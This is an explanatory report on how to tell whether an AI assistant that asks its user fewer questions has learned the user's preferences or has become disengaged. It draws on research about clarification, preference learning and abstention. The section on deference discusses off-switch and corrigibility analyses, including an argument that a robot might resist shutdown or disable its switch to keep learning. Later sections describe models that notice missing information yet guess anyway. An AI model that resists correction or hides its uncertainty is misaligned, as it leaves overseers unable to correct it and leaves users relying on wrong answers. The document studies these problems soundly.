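# Telling competence from disengagement when an AI assistant asks its user fewer questions

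## Why a falling rate of questions has several explanations

AI assistants now send emails, edit calendars, place orders and change code for their users. At many points, an assistant can either go ahead or stop and check with its user. Its asking rate is the share of tasks in which it stops to ask a question or hand the matter to a human. If this rate falls over some months of use, the assistant may have learned what its user wants, so it no longer needs to ask its old questions. Or it may have become disengaged, meaning that it now asks a smaller share of the questions it should ask. In the first case the user can safely give it more freedom, and in the second it needs repair, but a count of questions does not distinguish the two.

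The usual measures of success do not help explain a fall in questions, because an assistant that asks more will tend to score worse on them, whether or not its questions were justified. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) lists task success, task completion and turn efficiency (how few exchanges a task takes) as the most common measures for assistants in production.

Theory predicts some decline in a healthy system. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) analyses a robot with an off switch that a human can press, and traces the robot's incentive to accept correction to its uncertainty about its own objective. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines how obedience changes as a robot learns. The robot estimates a human's preferences from the human's orders, then does whatever the estimate recommends. As the estimate improves, the robot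 obeys less, until it follows an order only when the order is the best one available. But when the robot's model leaves out something the human cares about, the robot obeys less than it should, and may serve the human worse than a robot that follows every order. Following orders is not the same as asking questions, but a similar difficulty applies, since an assistant can ask fewer questions because it has learned well or because it has learned the wrong thing.

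### Three reasons to stop

An assistant may stop to ask a question because it lacks a fact, lacks permission, or faces a decision that is beyond its competence and that a human should make.

An assistant may ask a question to get a fact or to get permission, and the difference is easy to miss. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a set of 156 short test scenarios, includes one in which a user tells an assistant to tidy away the generated files among their downloads. That instruction reasonably covers moving a thumbnail image to the Trash, where the user can recover it for 30 days, but not deleting it permanently. An assistant that asks which of two identically named files the user means needs a fact, while one that asks whether it may permanently delete a file may already know every relevant fact and need only permission.

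An assistant may have several different reasons to stop and consult the user during one errand. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants to return a shirt and buy it in a larger size. The assistant finds several shirts in the order history and has to ask which one. Then the larger size turns out to be out of stock, and only the user can say what would do instead. If the price of the replacement has gone up, the assistant should get approval before it pays.

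Escalation, or handing a decision to a human, covers the remaining cases. *AgentAbstain* (2026) lists a capability gap alongside missing parameters and risks that need confirmation: an assistant that cannot do the task should acknowledge this while planning, instead of producing a best-effort approximation. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian reserve escalation mainly for commitments that need a human's authority and for doubts that a limited check has not settled. Their example of a missing fact is the request "give Sarah a bonus", which does not specify which Sarah, how much or why. To extend the example, an assistant that has those answers still needs approval to pay. If the payroll system then returns an unclear response, and one further check does not show whether the money went out, a human should take over.

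If an assistant asks fewer questions because it has learned its user's preferences, most of the decline should be in questions about facts. Learning that a user prefers aisle seats gives the assistant a fact, but not permission to spend more on a seat, and it doesn't make the assistant better at judging a contract.

### When a question is worth its cost

Questions take up the user's time, so an assistant should not ask whenever it has the slightest doubt. The simplest rule for where to stop comes from comparing two expected costs. Let p be the chance that the assistant is right if it acts alone. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, assume that a correct action costs nothing, that an error has a fixed cost, and that asking has a smaller fixed cost, which is the human's time. Acting alone then costs (1 − p) × the cost of an error, on average. Asking costs the same amount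 every time. So asking is cheaper when

cost of asking < (1 − p) × cost of an error,

and dividing by the cost of an error and rearranging gives the rule: ask when

p < 1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of an error).

If making an error is twice as bad as asking a question, the assistant should ask whenever its chance of being right is below 50%. The cutoff rises to 75% if an error is four times as bad, and to 98% if it is fifty times as bad.

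In practice the assistant can only estimate p, and a biased estimate moves the cutoff. If an error does four times as much harm as a question, an assistant that overrates itself by ten percentage points will act without asking unless its true chance of being right is below 65%. At a true chance of 70%, the expected harm from acting is 0.30 × 4 = 1.2 times the harm from asking.

Models also differ in the cutoff they apply. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight language models make yes-or-no predictions about hotel bookings, loan applications, toxic comments and film ratings. Each model saw a stated accuracy for the case, made its prediction, and then chose whether to act on it or escalate. The researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time, which was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. For two other models the estimate was above 100%, meaning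 that the fitted escalation rate stayed above one half even at perfect accuracy. Under the cost rule, a cutoff of 53% suits errors about twice as bad as a question, and 91% suits errors eleven times as bad. Neither model size nor architecture predicted the cutoff. A company that swaps the model behind its assistant could therefore see the asking rate rise or fall sharply with no change in what the assistant knows about its users.

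The rule is a simplification because it assumes that an answer removes the risk of error. *Value of Information* (2026) gives a more general rule, in which the assistant compares the expected value of its best action after an answer with that of its best action now, and asks only if the gain outweighs the burden of asking. A question has no value if its answer would not change the action, however unsure the assistant is. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) makes the related prediction that uncertainty matters most when mistakes have serious consequences.

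The harm from an error and the burden of a question also depend on the situation. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) argues that if the user can easily correct the result afterwards, an error does little harm and it may be best to act at once. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) divide the burden of asking into the interruption, the time the user spends answering, and the delay. They also consider having the assistant search for the answer instead. A purchasing assistant that lacks a specification may find it in the records of earlier orders, though each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed.

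The rule works less well for permissions than for facts. "Being right" would have to mean that the user would have approved, and even a good guess about approval is not approval. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian want policy, not the model's own judgement, to settle which actions need explicit consent. Under the rule, this means that whoever writes the policy treats the harm of an unauthorised action as so great that the cutoff approaches 100%, and the model must still ask however confident it has learned to be.

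### Need depends on what the assistant already knows

A needed question is one the assistant should ask, given what it knows at that moment and how serious an error would be. One assistant may therefore need to ask about a request that another can handle without asking.

For *iPrefBench*, Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built 130 phone tasks around this point. They run on a simulated iPhone whose fictional owner has a history of 3,051 recorded events. One request, "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", leaves open the restaurant, the time and the size of the party. Past reservations identify the restaurant, so asking about it would waste the user's time. The history doesn't settle when the user wants to eat tomorrow or with how many people, so the assistant has to ask. A new assistant without the history would have to ask about all three. The assistant can complete the task without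 asking anything only when no detail is left open.

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) similarly defines a round of interaction as ambiguous only relative to everything the assistant has seen so far, and its theory includes the share of ambiguous rounds as a parameter. The corresponding quantity in this report is π, the share of tasks that need a question. π falls when the assistant learns, but also when the tasks get easier or mistakes on them become less serious.

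### What goes into the asking rate

Every task either needs a question or does not. Let H, the hit rate, be how often the assistant asks when a question is needed, and F, the false-alarm rate, how often it asks when none is. Adding up the two groups gives

asking rate = πH + (1 − π)F.

The share of all tasks in which the assistant misses a needed question is π(1 − H).

Epidemiologists use the same identity for imperfect medical tests. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it from the law of total probability, with the prevalence of a disease in the place of π and the rate of positive tests in the place of the asking rate. (What they call sensitivity is the hit rate; signal detection theory uses that word for something else.) Solving for π gives

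π = (asking rate − F) ÷ (H − F).

In one example, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. After correction for the test's known error rates, the estimated prevalence was 2.4%. The correction was possible only because a separate validation study had compared the rapid test with a better one. Without such a study, the observed rate would be the only number available for estimating three unknowns: the true prevalence, the false positive rate and the false negative rate.

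Suppose 30% of an assistant's tasks need a question (π = 0.30), and the assistant asks one in 80% of those tasks (H = 0.80) and in 10% of the rest (F = 0.10). It then asks in 0.24 + 0.07 = 31% of all tasks and misses a needed question in 6%. Some months later, it asks in only about 12%. Three different assistants with these same starting values could have reached that rate.

| | π | H | F | Asking rate | Tasks with a missed question | Share of its questions that were needed |
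|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 31% | 6% | 77% |
| Assistant A | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 12% | 2% | 69% |
| Assistant B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 12% | 21% | 76% |
| Assistant C | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.007 | 12% | 19% | 96% |

Assistant A has learned its user's preferences, so fewer tasks need a question, and it still asks in four out of five of those that do. Assistant B faces as many tasks that need a question as before, but it no longer distinguishes them well from the rest. Assistant C distinguishes them as well as ever, but it has raised its asking threshold, so it requires more evidence of need before it asks. (In the cost rule, this corresponds to a lower cutoff for p.) Signal detection theory calls the ability that B has lost sensitivity and measures it by d′, and it measures the threshold by c. All three assistants handle about 88% of their tasks without asking,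 a share known as coverage, but in a thousand tasks A leaves out 20 needed questions, B 210 and C 189.

The last column shows why judging an assistant by the questions it asks can be misleading. Nearly all of C's questions were needed, so a reviewer who read them would find C the most discerning of the three and A the least. But the reviewer would overlook the misses, because they are all in tasks where the assistant asked no questions.

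B and C resemble failures that Ning and colleagues found. In some failed tasks, the assistant never treated the missing detail as an open choice. For example, when asked to book a round trip without being given dates, one assistant accepted the dates the app had filled in. In other tasks, the assistant saw the gap and guessed anyway. In its written reasoning, one model, Qwen3.8-27B, often considered whether to ask the user, then settled on a guess. The hit rates in the example are also plausible. The seven assistants in that test obtained between 11% and 44% of the details that only the user could supply, though this range counts details, while the example counts tasks.

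### Five explanations, singly and together

Two more explanations belong beside those three, which makes five:

1. The assistant has learned the user's preferences, and fewer tasks need a question.
2. The assistant has lost sensitivity and no longer notices when a question is needed.
3. The assistant has raised its asking threshold and asks only when the need is glaring.
4. The mix of tasks has become easier.
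5. The assistant has learned a preference wrongly, or a preference it once learned correctly has gone stale.

An easier mix of tasks can reproduce A's figures exactly, even if the assistant has learned nothing. The user may have begun to write fuller instructions or to take awkward tasks elsewhere. Anthropic's assistant Claude asks around twice as many questions on high-complexity tasks as on simple ones, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its AI agent tool calls are to do*, a press report on the company's usage data. Suppose an assistant asks in 16% of complex tasks and 8% of simple ones. If complex tasks fall from three quarters of the work to one quarter, its overall asking rate drops from 14% to 10% although the assistant has not changed. This does no direct harm, but the user may credit the assistant with knowledge it does not have, give it more freedom, and then bring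 back the difficult work.

Wrongly learned preferences are harder to classify as competence or disengagement. *HabitusMem* (2026), a study of memory for assistants, gives two examples: a user who has moved needs a new delivery address, and a gift chosen for a friend reveals little about the user's own taste. An assistant that misses either point won't ask, because by its own estimate it already has the answer. Relying on outdated preferences can make an assistant much less accurate. In a simulation in *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (2026), an assistant that relied on the choices that had worked most often reached 33.5% accuracy when preferences stayed the same, but 17.9% when the researchers redrew them halfway through.

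Permissions can also become outdated. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of assistants with lasting memory, warns that preferences can gradually be applied more broadly than the user intended, or after the user's authorization has lapsed. For example, a user who said "just book it" about a train ticket has not given permission to book a holiday without asking. The survey also notes that no current preference benchmark gives credit for declining to apply a preference.

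Stale preferences also show a limit of the identity, because whether a question is needed depends on what the assistant knows. If its records contain a hint of the move, such as a calendar entry for the removal van, a question was needed and failing to ask counts as a miss. If they contain no hint, no question was needed by the definition, and the hit rate stays as high as A's even though the parcel still goes to the old address. A good hit rate is therefore not enough to show that the assistant has learned the right thing, and someone has to check the results too.

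More than one explanation can be true at once. An assistant with π = 0.20, H = 0.50 and F = 0.03 also asks in about 12% of tasks. It has learned a good deal, since a third of the tasks that used to need a question no longer do, but it also fails to ask a needed question in 10% of all tasks, up from 6% at the start.

Ning and colleagues observed such a mixture when they varied how much of the user's history an assistant could see. With more history, the assistants asked fewer questions, and a larger share of them were necessary, because the history already contained many of the answers. But the assistants got no better at asking for details missing from the history. Qwen3.8-27B got worse, obtaining 21.2% of these details from the user, down from 33.6%.

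## How learning a user's preferences lowers the need to ask

As an assistant learns what its user prefers, it gets better at predicting the user's answers. Each answer then improves its next decision by less, until asking is no longer worth the interruption. The arithmetic behind this also shows what else should happen if learning is why the assistant asks less often.

### What an answer is worth

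In decision theory, the value of information is the improvement that an answer is expected to bring. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to papers by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. Because the assistant cannot know the answer in advance, it works out how good its best action would be after each possible answer, then averages these results, weighting each by the answer's probability. The value of the question is this average minus the result the assistant can expect from acting now.

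For example, an assistant has to book an aisle or a window seat, and a wrong seat is ten times as bad as a question. If the assistant is 60% sure that the user wants the aisle, booking it without asking has an expected loss of 0.4 × 10 = 4, where a question counts as a loss of 1. Asking avoids the expected loss of 4, for a net gain of 4 − 1 = 3. At 80% confidence the net gain is 1, and at 90% it is zero. With two options and a reliable answer, this calculation is the same as the cost rule from the previous section.

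An answer can also be valuable because it changes what the assistant is allowed to do. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) lists authorization among the things an answer can change, along with beliefs and the value of later actions. So asking for permission still has value even when the assistant is 99% sure that its user would approve.

Language models can estimate these quantities roughly. In *Value of Information*, a model assigned probabilities to the user's possible goals, simulated the answers to several candidate questions, and re-estimated the probabilities after each. This method matched or beat the best hand-tuned confidence threshold in 18 of 20 conditions. In a test that mixed animal-guessing games worth 1 point with medical diagnoses worth 10, it scored 14.14, while the best single threshold, which ignores the difference in stakes, scored 11.49.

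The approach worked less well in customer service. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with simulated customers and adapted the method into a gate that blocked questions expected to yield too little information. With the gate, questions took up slightly more of the customers' attention than with no restriction (30.7 against 29.5 on a 100-point scale), and a judge model rated them less worthwhile. Capping the number of questions and checking each proposed question against a record of what the customer had already said helped more. At the same cap, this check reduced the attention that questions took up by a further 13%, with little loss of task success. Removing the record but keeping the check lowered both task success and the judged value of the questions, which took up just as much attention. The record lasted only one session, but the experiment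 supports the basic idea that a question loses its value once the user has answered it.

An assistant can also ask less because it has become better at choosing questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained to ask questions on behalf of an agent that handles retail and airline requests. Each question earned a reward based on how much the exchange raised the model's probability for the user's true goal, and not asking earned zero. The untrained model intervened 4.2 times per task and the trained one 1.3 times, while the agent's success rate rose from 14.9% to 17.8%. The model had learned nothing about any particular user. In the identity for the asking rate, a fall like this can come from fewer false alarms, F, with π unchanged.

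### How many answers are enough

To see how the need to ask fades, assume that the user has some fixed tendency to choose the aisle, and that the assistant at first treats every tendency from 0% to 100% as equally likely (a uniform prior). After *a* aisle answers and *w* window answers, Bayes' rule gives

chance that the next answer is "aisle" = (*a* + 1) ÷ (*a* + *w* + 2).

The assistant must be 90% sure before it books without asking. It starts at 50%, and seven aisle answers in a row bring it to 8/9, or 89%. The eighth brings it to (8 + 1) ÷ (8 + 2) = 90%, and it stops asking. If a wrong seat is ten times as bad as a question, the value of asking has meanwhile fallen from 5 to 1, which is exactly what a question costs. (This looks only at the next booking. An assistant that also counted the benefit to later bookings would ask for somewhat longer.)

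The 90% requirement applies to the user's next choice, not to their general preference. After three aisle answers, the chance that the user prefers the aisle more often than not is already 94%. An assistant that applied the requirement to that chance would stop asking five answers earlier and book more wrong seats.

Now suppose the user corrects the ninth booking to a window seat. The estimate drops to 9/11, or 82%, and the assistant starts asking again. The estimate needs nine more aisle answers to get back to 90%. But after 50 consistent answers, the estimate is 98%. Four corrections lower it only to 51/56, or 91%, and a fifth lowers it to 51/57, just under 90%. If the user has changed their mind, the assistant with the longer record will book five wrong seats before it asks.

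Discounting old evidence helps the assistant adapt faster when the user's preferences change. One way to do this is to multiply the weight of all earlier answers by a fixed factor below one whenever a new answer arrives, leaving the prior unchanged.

| Factor applied to old answers | Consistent answers before the assistant stops asking | Contrary answers that restore asking after 50 consistent ones |
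|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 8 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 16 | 1 |
| 0.8 | never stops | – |

The assistant needs answers with a total weight of 8 to reach 90%. With a factor of 0.8, the total never exceeds 5, so the assistant never stops asking. The best factor depends on how often the preference changes, and a user's taste in lunch probably changes more often than their choice of seat.

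This kind of discounting works only when new answers arrive, and an assistant that has stopped asking gets few of them. If it counts every booking the user leaves unchanged as another answer in favor of the aisle, it treats silence as approval and becomes more confident without new evidence. Discounting by elapsed time avoids this. If the weight of each answer halves every year, a record of 50 answers falls below the required 8 after about two years and eight months, and the assistant asks again even if nobody has complained.

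Even if the user's preferences don't change, the assistant can stop asking too early by chance. A user who picks the aisle only 80% of the time has about a one in six chance of choosing it eight times in a row. The assistant would then book without asking and get about one seat in five wrong until enough corrections accumulated.

### Guessing one preference from another

Preferences are often related, so one answer can make several other questions unnecessary. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, a paper for the FORC conference on responsible computing, model this with two groups of users who have opposite tastes. Each user has *n* yes-or-no preferences. Members of one group start with "yes" on all of them and members of the other with "no", and then each preference flips with probability *p*, which adds individual variation. The assistant knows these probabilities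 but not which group the user belongs to. It asks about *k* preferences and guesses the rest, and the user's utility is

*n* − *k* − (number of wrong guesses).

In other words, the user benefits from every preference that the assistant gets right without asking.

With ten preferences, two groups of equal size and *p* = 10%, an assistant that asks nothing gets five right on average. If it asks one question, it can guess the other nine with 82% accuracy, which gives 7.4. A second question lowers the figure to 6.6, because the burden of asking it outweighs what the answer adds. If *p* is 40%, one answer is such weak evidence about the other preferences that asking (4.7) is worse than not asking (5).

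The result changes when one group is much larger. With 90% of users in one group and *p* at 10% again, the assistant does best on average by asking no questions. It gets 8.2 preferences right, against 7.4 with one question. But users in the majority get nine of their ten preferences satisfied, while those in the minority get one. Park and colleagues find that giving more weight to the worst-off users can justify more questions, though in their model the best number of questions falls again when aversion to inequality is extreme. They also tested this on the sushi rankings of 5,000 people, treating each question as equivalent to 0.3 of a wrong guess. Four questions were best for average utility, and nine or all ten were best when inequality counted heavily.

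The model covers a single encounter and does not yet include memory across sessions. It still suggests another way to misread a low asking rate. An assistant may ask a user very little because it knows what *other* users want. Its asking rate would then be low from the first day, and its errors would fall mostly on people with unusual tastes. An average error rate could hide those errors.

### What real learning predicts

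An assistant that has eight answers from a user about seats and none about hotels should stop asking about seats but keep asking about hotels. If learning explains a lower asking rate, questions should decrease only on subjects the user has given evidence about, or on closely related ones. If questions also disappear on subjects the user has never addressed, something else is contributing, such as an easier mix of tasks or a higher threshold for asking.

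In tasks where the assistant does not ask, its error rate should also stay within the rate that its confidence requirement allows. That may still be more errors than before, because the assistant made hardly any mistakes with seats while it asked about every one. Once it stops asking at 90% confidence, it may get up to one booking in ten wrong, averaged over many preferences, and still be within its rule.

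The assistant should start asking questions again when the situation is new or the user changes their mind. It can learn little from a user's eight solo business trips about which seats they want when flying with a small child.

In *MULTISESSIONCOLLAB*, Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether an assistant can learn a user's preferences over repeated sessions. They simulated 100 users, each with three preferences about how an assistant should behave, such as keeping answers to three sentences or outlining a plan first. Each user worked through 20 problems, one per session, from each of five sets covering mathematics, logic, general knowledge and medicine. Whenever a reply broke a preference, the user objected and made no progress until the assistant complied. An assistant with memory wrote notes after each session on what the user liked and had those notes available in later sessions.

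The table gives averages per session across all five problem sets. "Corrections" is the number of times the user had to insist on a preference, which the researchers call user effort. Length is the number of messages from both sides.

| Model | Success without → with memory | Corrections without → with memory | Length without → with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 41.8% → 46.4% | 2.98 → 1.96 | 16.0 → 14.5 |
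| gpt-oss-20b | 42.4% → 45.5% | 3.00 → 2.65 | 15.4 → 14.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.0% → 35.5% | 2.63 → 2.11 | 15.7 → 14.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 36.2% → 35.2% | 2.67 → 2.62 | 14.8 → 14.7 |

For Llama-3.3-70B, corrections and length fell most steeply in the first five sessions and then levelled off, roughly as the Bayesian example suggests, since early answers move the estimate more than later ones. Success rose at the same time, so the user was not just putting up with worse help. Qwen-2.5-7B, by contrast, needed slightly fewer corrections with memory but also solved fewer problems. Training it to write better notes raised its success to 39.6% and cut corrections to 2.01, which suggests that whether memory helped depended on whether the notes were right.

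In a smaller study, 19 people worked with both kinds of assistant for three sessions each. By the third session, the median conversation in the coding-only group took 6 turns with memory and 10 without. In the group that mixed writing, mathematics and coding, the figures were 4 and 8, though participants felt that personalization worked less well. Their impression is some evidence that preferences learned on one kind of task transfer imperfectly to another, so questions should return when the kind of task changes.

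These results support the prediction about errors better than the one about questions, because Mehri and colleagues counted the user's corrections, not the assistant's questions. The simulated preferences also never changed, so the experiment could not show whether an assistant notices when a user's preferences change. Some of the preferences were about being asked. One kind of user wanted the assistant to confirm each step before going on, and another objected to repeated requests for confirmation. An assistant that learns the second preference will rightly ask less, even about matters it understands no better than before, because the user dislikes repeated requests.

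### Should deference fade as knowledge grows?

If asking becomes less valuable as an assistant learns, letting a human overrule it may too. *The Off-Switch Game*, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, analyzes deference in terms of the value of information. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a human decide whether to switch it off. Only the human knows what the action is worth to them.

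Suppose the robot believes there is an 80% chance that the action is worth +10 to the human and a 20% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 6 on average. Waiting is worth 8, because the human will block the action in the bad case. The robot's incentive to wait is the difference, 2. It falls to 0.2 at 98% confidence and to zero at certainty. The paper proves that with a perfectly rational human the incentive is never negative, and that it stays positive as long as the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

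The value of waiting can become negative if the human is fallible. Suppose the human makes the wrong decision 10% of the time. A robot that is 80% sure still does better by waiting (an expected payoff of 7 against 6), but one that is 98% sure does better by going ahead (9.6 against 8.8). In this simple version, the robot should wait exactly when the human's judgement is more reliable than its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should not offer an off switch to a toddler on board. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later solved the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

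The off-switch game is part of a wider proposal called assistance games, in which a machine's only goal is to satisfy a human's preferences, which it must infer from what the human does. On this view, the machine should defer less as it learns more about those preferences. Milli and colleagues point out that a robot that follows every order can never do better than the person giving the orders, who sometimes makes mistakes.

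The case for a robot deferring less over time depends on it having a good model of the human. For example, a user might want the aisle on long flights and the window on short ones, while the assistant's records leave out flight length. If 19 of every 20 flights are long, the assistant's estimate that the user wants the aisle settles near 95%. It then books the aisle without asking, gets every short flight wrong, and treats each correction as a rare exception. Milli and colleagues suggest a safeguard. The robot obeys every order during a trial period and checks whether each one fits some preferences its model can represent. If too many orders do not fit, it keeps obeying. In their simulations, a trial of ten orders improved results when the model lacked something important and did no lasting harm when the model was complete.

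Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that such safeguards fail when the error lies deeper. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the formal version of an assistance game.) In his example, a programming error gives the robot a wrong sign in its reward function 10% of the time. In half of those cases, the faulty robot takes an action with a payoff of -50 for the human, whose highest possible payoff is 2. The robot ignores an order to shut down because the action looks best to it whatever the human's preferences turn out to be, so the order gives it no useful information. The game has a negative expected value for the human, whatever orders they give. If the designers instead hard-code the robot to obey the shutdown order, the human can secure an expected value of +0.9, provided the robot cannot avoid the situations in which the shutdown button works.

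Carey also describes an error that the trial period would miss. If the robot's model merges a good action and a bad one into a single category, the robot will predict the human's choices perfectly and then carry out the bad action. An email assistant that recorded both "archive" and "delete" as "tidying up" would make this mistake. He proposes a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system is wrong.

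Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raises a broader objection, the problem of fully updated deference. A robot that defers only because it has something to learn will stop deferring once it has learned all it can. If it foresees that point, it may resist being switched off now so that it can finish learning and act on its conclusions. In a related caveat, *The Off-Switch Game* acknowledges that its robot learns only from the human's decision, and that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, consult them, and then decide.

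Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) records an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper. Russell replies that "keep observing" is an action like any other, so unless it is guaranteed to be harmless, the robot should announce it and let the human object. He also argues that the objection assumes a robot certain of something false, which could happen only if its designers had ruled out the truth from the start. He adds that a robot whose final estimate was slightly off would still serve people far better than they could serve themselves. Yudkowsky answers that a robot stops investigating when more evidence no longer seems worth gathering, which can happen well short of certainty. In his view, any learning rule people currently know how to write would end far from what humans value.

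According to Astral Codex Ten, the crux is whether the machine could end up with a wrong model that no correction can fix. Russell's argument fits the seat-booking assistant with the uniform prior, which has ruled nothing out, so enough contrary answers will always correct its model. The critics' argument fits the assistant that ignores flight length, because it cannot represent what its user wants and more answers of the same kind will not help.

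A third position is that deference should not depend on uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves, for a broad class of problems, that no single reward function can make an agent meet all of a standard set of conditions for accepting correction. It proposes separate safety objectives that take strict priority over the task. An everyday assistant could separate the two in the same way. It would ask fewer questions about seats as it learned the user's preferences, but however well it knew the user, it would still have to stop when told and get approval before spending money.

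## How an assistant stops asking questions it should ask

An assistant may be disengaged because of how its developer trained the model, or it may become disengaged during use. If training is the cause, the number of questions will probably drop on the day of a model update and on every subject at once. When an assistant asks less because it is learning the user's preferences, the drop is gradual and happens one subject at a time.

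To find out why an assistant misses needed questions, researchers have to measure how often it asks when a question is needed (its hit rate) and how often it asks when one isn't (its false-alarm rate). They can use these rates to calculate d′, a measure of how well the assistant distinguishes the two cases. d′ is zero when the rates are equal, and it doesn't change when only the assistant's threshold for asking moves. A study that measures only the hit rate can show that an assistant asks too little, but not whether it has become less able to tell when a question is needed or has raised its threshold.

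### Training on people's preferences

Developers usually train a language model on examples of good replies (supervised fine-tuning), then on a rater's choices between pairs of replies (preference training). A clarifying question does badly in these comparisons if the rater doesn't see the conversation that follows, because that is where the question helps.

For *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took real conversations in which one person taught, persuaded or emotionally supported another. They had a model write its own version of each of the expert's messages, then compared it with the original. GPT-3.5 asked for clarification 85% less often than the teachers did, and never in the other two kinds of conversation. To look for a cause, the researchers gave a small open model, Mistral 7B, increasing amounts of preference training. The more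 training it had, the less its clarifying questions coincided with those of the human supporters (a correlation of −0.78).

That correlation measures where the model asked questions, not how often. Clarifying questions appeared in 0.5% of its messages before preference training and 0.9% after, a difference well within the margin of error. In a second group of models, trained on human feedback, preference training reduced the frequency of clarifications, follow-up questions and acknowledgments by an average of 7% or 12%, depending on the method. Agreement with humans about where to use them fell much more, by 39% or 43%, which suggests that the models became less sensitive to when these were needed. The evidence is weak, though, because two human supporters agreed only moderately about when to clarify, and the questions humans asked were not necessarily needed.

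The training data could also raise a model's threshold for asking questions. In one widely used set of preference data, Shaikh and colleagues found questions in 13.8% of the preferred replies and 18.4% of the rejected ones. A model trained on these pairs could learn that questions are slightly unwelcome whether or not they are needed.

Later evidence is more mixed. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model abstains when it cannot properly answer, for example when a user asks how much medicine to give a dog without stating its weight. Asking for the weight, expressing uncertainty and replying "I don't know" all count as abstaining. The benchmark contains over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. The researchers ran it on Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a version after each stage of training. Supervised and preference training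 made the model abstain more on most kinds of unanswerable question, but abstention on questions with missing context, such as the one about the dog, dropped sharply during supervised training. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training data contained few examples of this kind. So preference training does not always suppress questions, and its effect probably depends on which responses the data reward.

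### Training on correct answers

Tülu 3's last stage of training rewarded answers that a program could check, mostly in mathematics, and made the model abstain less. The rule from the first section suggests why. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0, and a question also earns 0 because it is not an answer. Asking and answering wrongly then each earn 1 point less than a correct answer. The cutoff is 1 − (1 ÷ 1) = 0, so a model that maximizes its reward will guess however unsure it is.

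Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, are trained heavily to give correct answers. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, with declines even in mathematics and science, the subjects they were trained on. Letting one of them think longer improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The models often expressed uncertainty in their chains of thought but left it out of their final answers.

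This last observation suggests a raised threshold, an explanation that Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested more directly in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*. They gave five open reasoning models math problems that could not be solved, often because a key fact had been deleted. They instructed the models to reply "I don't know" if information was missing, but the models did so in only 17% to 54% of cases. Otherwise, the models invented the missing fact or kept reasoning until they ran out of space.

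The researchers then looked for signs that the models had noticed the problem. When they interrupted a model that was heading for failure and demanded an answer, it often replied "I don't know". This is fairly weak evidence, because a model interrupted many times has many chances to give that reply. The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations. By the end of the reasoning, most of the classifiers could distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems with over 80% accuracy, though they may have picked up traces of how the problems had been altered.

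Liu and colleagues got stronger evidence from an intervention. They monitored the internal signal and encouraged the model to abstain when the signal indicated that a problem was unsolvable. The smallest Llama-based model's abstention rate on unsolvable problems rose from 17% to 61%, while its accuracy on solvable ones fell only from 62% to 61%. The model evidently had information about which problems were unsolvable but had not been using it in its final decision. Pochampally's DelegationBench also shows a gap between models' judgments and their actions.

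*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in newer open models of up to 32 billion parameters. The models identified the missing information within about the first quarter of their reasoning but kept reasoning. They wrote at least as much about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones. In a parallel experiment, 83 people spent about the same time on both kinds of question and abstained more accurately than the reasoning models.

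The damage seems to be reversible. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four small models with a reward that penalized them for reasoning further once they had settled whether anything was missing. Abstention performance improved by 14.7% on average, the chains of thought became 44% shorter, and the models could still answer ordinary questions.

Training on final answers can also stop a model from gathering information at all. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MultiAgent-OPD*, describe a case that concerns searching a text collection, not asking a user. A "leader" divides a question into parts, "searchers" look up evidence and write reports, and an "answerer" gives the final answer. One language model plays all three roles. In one version of the training, the searchers' reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. The researchers followed this version on 1,000 fixed questions:

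| Training step | Runs that produced an answer | Runs with no search | Correct answers, share of all runs | Correct answers, share of runs that produced one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.8% | 1.2% | 27.0% | 42% |
| 200 | 78.8% | 0.4% | 30.9% | 39% |
| 300 | 49.9% | 0.5% | 26.0% | 52% |
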